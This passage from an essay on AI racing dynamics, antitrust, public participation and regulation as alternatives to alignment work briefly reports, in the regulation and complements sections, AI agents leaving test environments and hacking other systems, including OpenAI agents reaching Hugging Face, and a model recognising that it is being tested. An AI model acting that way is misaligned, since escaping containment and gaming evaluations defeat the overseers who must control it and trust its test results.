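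Critics can fairly say that nobody forced the companies to sign the leases. Competition may have encouraged them, but their boards approved the leases, and executives created part of the pressure they now describe. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so many shareholders also have a reason to dislike a slowdown.

### When restraint looks like a cartel

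On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that went further than the July statement. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei wanted companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him.

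Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued the four companies in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an antitrust exemption.

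The table shows why the complaint is not absurd. Two petrol stations considering price-fixing face the same scores. They get 3 each if both keep prices high and 2 each if both cut them, and a station that undercuts the other gets 4 while its rival gets 1. Antitrust law tries to keep them both at 2, because drivers gain when prices fall. The scores cover only the companies, so they are the same for a safety agreement and a cartel. The difference depends on how the agreement affects everyone else, and a subscriber who wants a better chatbot may judge that differently from a neighbour who fears rogue agents.

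The companies may not have agreed to anything. American courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement, and three executives publicly endorsing a rival's essay is weak evidence of one. Berkowitz observed at the time that it wasn't yet clear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

Still, the risk of being sued could discourage the conversations that would let rivals trust each other. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety talks, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley had said there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. His worry about collusion is reasonable, but unless some public body takes part in the talks, companies that try to escape the race together will look as if they are dividing up a market.

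### "They could just stop"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the July statement, "It is their company. They could just stop." In September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted to shape regulation in their own favour.

If only one company stops, the others carry on. The objection applies better to all the companies together, and it is stronger because they compete repeatedly. Suppose one company, Alder, slows down for as long as its competitor, Birch, does, but races in every later round if Birch races once. By racing, Birch gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). If there is always at least an even chance of another round, Birch can't expect to gain by racing. The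 companies could keep to the slower pace without a secret meeting if each habitually responded to what the other did last time.

This works only if each company can see what the others are doing, and companies can see each other's new products but not the training runs inside each other's data centres. It also works only if there will be another round. The signatories fear that AI systems could soon speed up their own development, and a company that got there first might pull so far ahead that the others could not punish it by racing later.

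Critics who regard such a runaway lead as science fiction should therefore press Sinofsky's objection harder. If they are right, no company can win the race for good, and the companies have much less excuse for failing to restrain themselves. But if the companies sincerely believe that one of them can, that belief makes the race harder to stop, even if it is false.

### How a government could change the scores

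The critics' best answer is that governments can change the scores. Suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that races. If Birch slows down, Alder now gets 3 points by slowing down and 2 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by slowing down and 0 by racing. Alder does better by slowing down whatever Birch does, and any penalty above 1 point would have the same effect.

The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If inspectors catch only 40 per cent of the companies that race, a penalty of 2 lowers a racing company's payoff by 0.8 on average, and racing is again the better choice. This is why the July signatories asked for technical tools as well as political ones. Inspectors need to be able to tell whether a company is training a more powerful model than it admits.

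Parliament gave the Staffordshire potters the law they wanted in 1864, when it brought the potteries under the Factory Acts. Marx reported that within sixteen months the potteries had made the changes that manufacturers had called impossible. The rules applied to everyone, so no firm had to fear a local competitor who ignored them.

The American government has shown that it can stop a release. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July statement, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. She adds that the administration did this with few rules and little transparency. It did not use this power to slow the industry as a whole. In September President Trump said that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Some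 state lawmakers want to do more. Their *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the summer's incidents "a warning shot".

Trump's answer shifts the race from companies to countries. If Alder is American and Birch is Chinese, an American penalty slows only Alder, which gets 1 while Birch gets 4. No parliament has authority over both countries. In response to the July statement, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories had partly conceded this point by listing countries among those that will not slow down alone.

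An agreement is still possible. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks it could begin with the United States and China alone, and two governments may find it easier to monitor each other than many companies would. Condon reports that in September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI and coordinate on safety. But sharing information is a much smaller step than letting the other side inspect your data centres. The critics' answer is therefore convincing for a race among American companies, but much less so for a race between countries.

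### Choosing a move and choosing the result

Identifiable people at OpenAI decided to train GPT-6.1 Astra and then decided not to release it, so they control which systems OpenAI builds and sells. Nobody controls the pace of the industry in the same sense, because it results from many such decisions and no company can choose it. Similarly, Josiah Wedgwood's firm set children's working hours in its own potteries but not across Staffordshire.

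A company that races because its rivals do is still responsible for the harm its own models cause. Governments are responsible too, because an official who could change the incentives for companies at home and declines to do so has made a choice.

No one controls the pace of AI development, so the political critics are wrong to think that control is merely in the wrong hands. If it were, the public could take over by replacing a few people. But an OpenAI board elected by the public would face the same scores as the present one, and Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies would not have to wait for it.

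## Do alignment and ethics displace political control, and do the alternatives work?

Governments could change the incentives that keep AI companies racing, but some critics think alignment research and AI ethics make governments slower to act. Critics who call this work misdirected usually mean that the effort would have done more good elsewhere. To show that, they need evidence that technical and ethical work detracts from political control, and that political remedies work as their supporters hope.

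### Waiting for a solution

Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment "that may never come" could delay measures that society already needs. Suppose a minister has drafted a law that gives people a human hearing whenever an AI system refuses them a benefit. The company that sells the system tells her that next year's model will rarely make mistakes, so she postpones the law. A year later, the company tells her the same thing. It may be sincere both times, but claimants have gone without hearings because she relied on its forecast.

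Großmann presents this as a risk but names no measure that anyone has postponed for this reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, his example of people who expect a complete solution, wants to halt all AI development in the meantime, a more drastic political measure than most of the critics propose. Lawmakers are more likely to wait if they believe alignment is nearly solved, but senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that it is not.

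Technical research could also take money from political work. But Coefficient Giving's spending on advanced AI did so only if the funder would otherwise have spent the money on something like legal aid for people harmed by automated decisions, rather than on something unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Critics more often argue that warnings about future AI distract people from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) unhelpful. Critics add that such warnings suit technology companies, which would rather discuss hypothetical machines than their existing products.

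Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

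The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual statistical test by chance, so the last column shows which results remained statistically significant after a correction for this.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Survived correction |
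|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI could cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI could cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI could cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Immediate harm is likely | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harm would be serious | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
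| Immediate harm would be serious | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines had distracted people, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen. Only one rating did, by 0.42 in the second experiment. The third experiment was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Based on its figures, the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so it gives little support to a fall of 0.42. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

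*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. Reading five headlines is also far less exposure than years of news coverage. The ratings cannot measure some kinds of displacement, because a participant can give both dangers an eight, while a legislative committee with ten days for hearings has to divide them between topics. If it spends six days on rogue agents, it has four left for automated benefits decisions, even if every member thinks the two equally important. A public survey cannot show how lawmakers divide their time or how governments and donors divide their budgets.

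Warnings about dangerous AI have at least reached lawmakers, who have acted on a fear that many alignment researchers share. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that recent laws in California and New York refer to the risk that an advanced model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It is unknown whether legislators would otherwise have done more for benefits claimants.

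Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about it have not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They find that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern. A group that wants public control of AI may therefore waste money on campaigns about extinction, but that waste would come from its choice of message, not from alignment research.

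### Seventy-six projects in Barcelona

The political critics' own remedies also need testing. Cugurullo cites Barcelona and San Francisco as examples of citizens influencing technology. Barcelona's council consults residents through Decidim, a free online platform. In a process that began in 2020, the council let residents choose how to spend €30 million on local projects.

According to Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026), 64,571 people took part and submitted 1,982 proposals. Council staff judged 823 of them feasible and publicly explained each rejection. Residents cut the list to 204, worked out the details with staff, and chose 76 in a final vote. One winner was a cricket ground proposed by young women, mostly from migrant families, who might never have persuaded the council by themselves.

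Residents had real power over these projects, but the council set limits. It fixed the budget, and its staff removed more than half of the proposals before the vote. The projects that Decidim describes are greener streets and sports grounds, not AI systems. If residents had been choosing a program to process benefits claims, staff would have had to tell them how often each program wrongly refused people, just as they told them what a cricket ground would cost. The council also decided who could vote. It let 14-year-olds vote but excluded anyone not on the municipal register.

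Popularity seems to help proposals get accepted, but not to help them progress afterwards. In a master's thesis, *Bridging Digital Politics and Local Action*, Miezejeski (2025) analysed 31,775 proposals on Barcelona's platform. The council was more likely to accept those with more supporters, more comments or a mention at a meeting. Among accepted proposals, supporters and comments made no detectable difference to how far the work had progressed. The acceptance result may exaggerate the public's influence, because Miezejeski counted unreviewed proposals together with rejected ones, and popular proposals may have been more likely to get a review.

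Participation also depends on politicians, who can withdraw it. Peiruza-Parga, Balcells and colleagues (2026), in *Between Resilience and Abandonment*, followed 90 Catalan municipalities that had used Decidim for such budgets. Councils were more likely to abandon them when a new party took power, particularly a mainstream centre-left party. Towns with formal rules on participation, or a strong habit of it, were more likely to keep them. In *Decidim, a Technopolitical Network for Participatory Democracy*, Decidim's founders Barandiaran, Calleja-López and colleagues (2024) call the project "necessary but insufficient" for democracy, which they think also requires economic equality.

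### The robots San Francisco banned

On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. The police did not plan to give the robots guns but wanted to be able to attach explosives to them. A week later, after protests outside City Hall, the board unanimously banned lethal use "for now", according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022). POLICE Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reported that Gordon Mar, a supervisor who changed his vote, had grown uneasy about the precedent for other cities.

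The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still bans officers from using robots as a deadly force option. The department reports in its *2025 Annual Report* that officers used ground robots seven times outside training that year, to look for suspects, and that internal audits found no violations. This is reassuring, although the police did the audits themselves.

The protesters succeeded partly because a state law meant the board had to vote in public. The law requires police to list their military-style equipment and get elected officials to approve its use. If it hadn't existed, officers might have attached explosives to a robot without seeking approval.

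The ban did not require anyone to align the robots, because officers steer them by remote control. Although it was celebrated as a victory over AI, it concerned machines that made no decisions. The ban did need a moral argument. The ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco's Killer Robot Debate* objected that robots let officers kill impersonally and from a distance. It also cited data showing that the city's police were 9.7 times more likely to kill Black people than white people between 2013 and 2021. Supporters of the original policy made a moral argument too. They wanted to save lives when an attacker could not be stopped safely in any other way.

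In March 2024 the city's voters loosened other controls on police technology. Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E* explains that the measure let police use drones during car chases or in place of them, and install surveillance and facial-recognition cameras without approval from the police commission or the board. It passed by 54 to 46 per cent. In a later poll reported by Police1, 72 per cent of residents supported police use of drones and live cameras in active investigations. Police flew drones about 1,122 times in the first eight months of 2025, including training flights.

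Facial recognition is much closer to AI than a remote-controlled robot is, and here the public used its power to remove a check. Critics who want public control must accept that the public may welcome a technology the critics dislike. They can reasonably object that a narrow majority should not decide how much surveillance everyone else must live with, but that is an argument about rights, and moral and political philosophers have to help settle it.

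### Public rules for a chatbot

Anthropic has tried letting the public write rules for a model. In 2023, it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described the results in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on the needs of disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on tests covering nine social characteristics, and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the list it used for its Claude 3 models.

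This is a small change to a product, and Anthropic's staff wrote the longer constitution that replaced the list in 2026. The company also chose whom to ask and left out suggestions without broad support, which could exclude a principle that mattered greatly to a minority. Kolt and colleagues say it is not yet clear how far companies will adopt such methods for models that many people use.

Even so, the experiment connects public control to technical alignment more directly than Barcelona or San Francisco does. A thousand people's votes for impartiality could affect a model only because researchers knew how to train it on written principles. The researchers also needed tests of bias to find out whether the votes had made any difference. Someone also had to judge that a list with broad support was a better target than one that gave more weight to minorities.

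### Regulators and lawsuits

Law has an advantage over consultation because companies cannot simply ignore the law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026), fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, which is large enough to affect its safety decisions.

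The Commission has so far used these powers cautiously. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine a finished model but not the testing that led to the break-ins.

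How well these powers work depends on the tests available to the Commission. Good tests can estimate how often an agent escapes the environment meant to contain it, but they can't determine how much of that risk Europeans should have to accept in return for a better model.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the same two companies under older consumer-protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly asked for documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify* (2026) says the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models. The agency has not announced any findings, but the threat alone may make companies more careful.

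The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. To show deception, it can compare what a company told customers about its safeguards with how the model and the company behaved. A precise promise in a company's charter could become evidence against the company, but a vague promise of safety is hard to test this way. This partly answers the complaint that nothing enforces published principles, though it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Unfairness requires more judgement, because under American law the FTC must show that a practice causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A law written for consumers may also be a poor fit for the case of a benefits claimant who never bought the model.

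A third attempt would go much further. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own leaders, who have warned that AI could threaten humanity.

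The suit has not yet changed anything, but it fits poorly with the view that talk of catastrophe helps companies avoid regulation, because campaigners have used that talk as evidence for stopping them. An order against all five companies would remove the fear that whoever stops first will lose to the others, though it would not bind companies in China. The judge would have to decide which models count as the most advanced, which requires measuring what they can do. The judge would also have to decide whether a risk that experts estimate very differently is serious enough to justify halting work that might cure diseases.

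### Systems that follow the law

Kolt and colleagues propose making AI systems themselves follow the law, an approach they call legal alignment. They distinguish it from regulation, which applies to the people and companies that make or use AI. A legally aligned system would obey the rules that would bind a person doing the same job. For example, it would not make fraudulent claims when advertising a product, even if fraud law does not apply to software.

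The proposal's main attraction is that companies would not have to invent all the rules. In a democracy, elected legislatures make laws in public, and voters can replace the legislators. Gabriel and Lazar, who helped write the proposal, have both argued that powerful AI needs principles people can accept as legitimate.

Kolt and colleagues also want AI systems to use lawyers' methods for interpreting rules. Suppose a company forbids its agent to delete customers' records, then asks it to merge duplicates. Read literally, the rule may allow the agent to merge two records and lose an old address. An agent that considered the rule's purpose would keep the address or ask first. Legal ideas about trust and delegation, such as the duties of someone who acts for another person, could also help engineers design agents that people can rely on.

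The approach has not yet achieved much outside research. Kolt and colleagues say that California's and New York's laws offer it some support, but regret the lack of wider institutional backing. The approach also faces practical difficulties. An agent might work for a customer in Texas, run on a computer in Ireland and write to a tenant in Germany, and someone has to decide whose law it should follow. Many crimes depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine. Engineers would still have to make the system obey the law and test whether it does.

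Law is also an incomplete moral standard. The landlord's assistant that left out a tenant's right to more time may have broken no law, and a benefits agency can treat claimants harshly within the rules. In a dictatorship, a model that obeyed the law might censor criticism of the government. Kolt and colleagues accept much of this. They call legal alignment a "lower bound" on acceptable behaviour and say it cannot replace regulation.

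### When each kind of work makes the other more useful

Economists call two things complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when more of one makes the other less necessary. Measurement and political authority are usually complements. Suppose safety tests detect 80 per cent of dangerous models before release, but the regulator acts on only 10 per cent of the warnings. The regulator then stops 8 per cent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.1). Perfect tests would raise this to only 10 per cent, while acting on half the warnings from the existing tests would raise it to 40 per cent.

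With those numbers, a critic could fairly say that more money for tests would be misdirected, even though the regulator needs them. If the tests detected only 10 per cent of dangerous models and the regulator acted on 80 per cent of its warnings, improving the tests would be the better investment. Two kinds of work can therefore complement each other and still compete for the same budget. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face after staff had seen two alerts and restarted the tests, so in that case acting on warnings was the weaker part. When a regulator relies on a test that the model has recognised as a test, detection is the weaker part.

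Some political decisions make technical work unnecessary. San Francisco's ban meant that nobody had to teach a police robot when it may kill. A city that refuses to automate benefits decisions does not need to align a model that makes them, although it may still need inspectors to check that officials are not using one. Technical work can also make some political decisions unnecessary. If a model invents policy clauses and nobody wants it to, its developer can fix the fault without a political decision.
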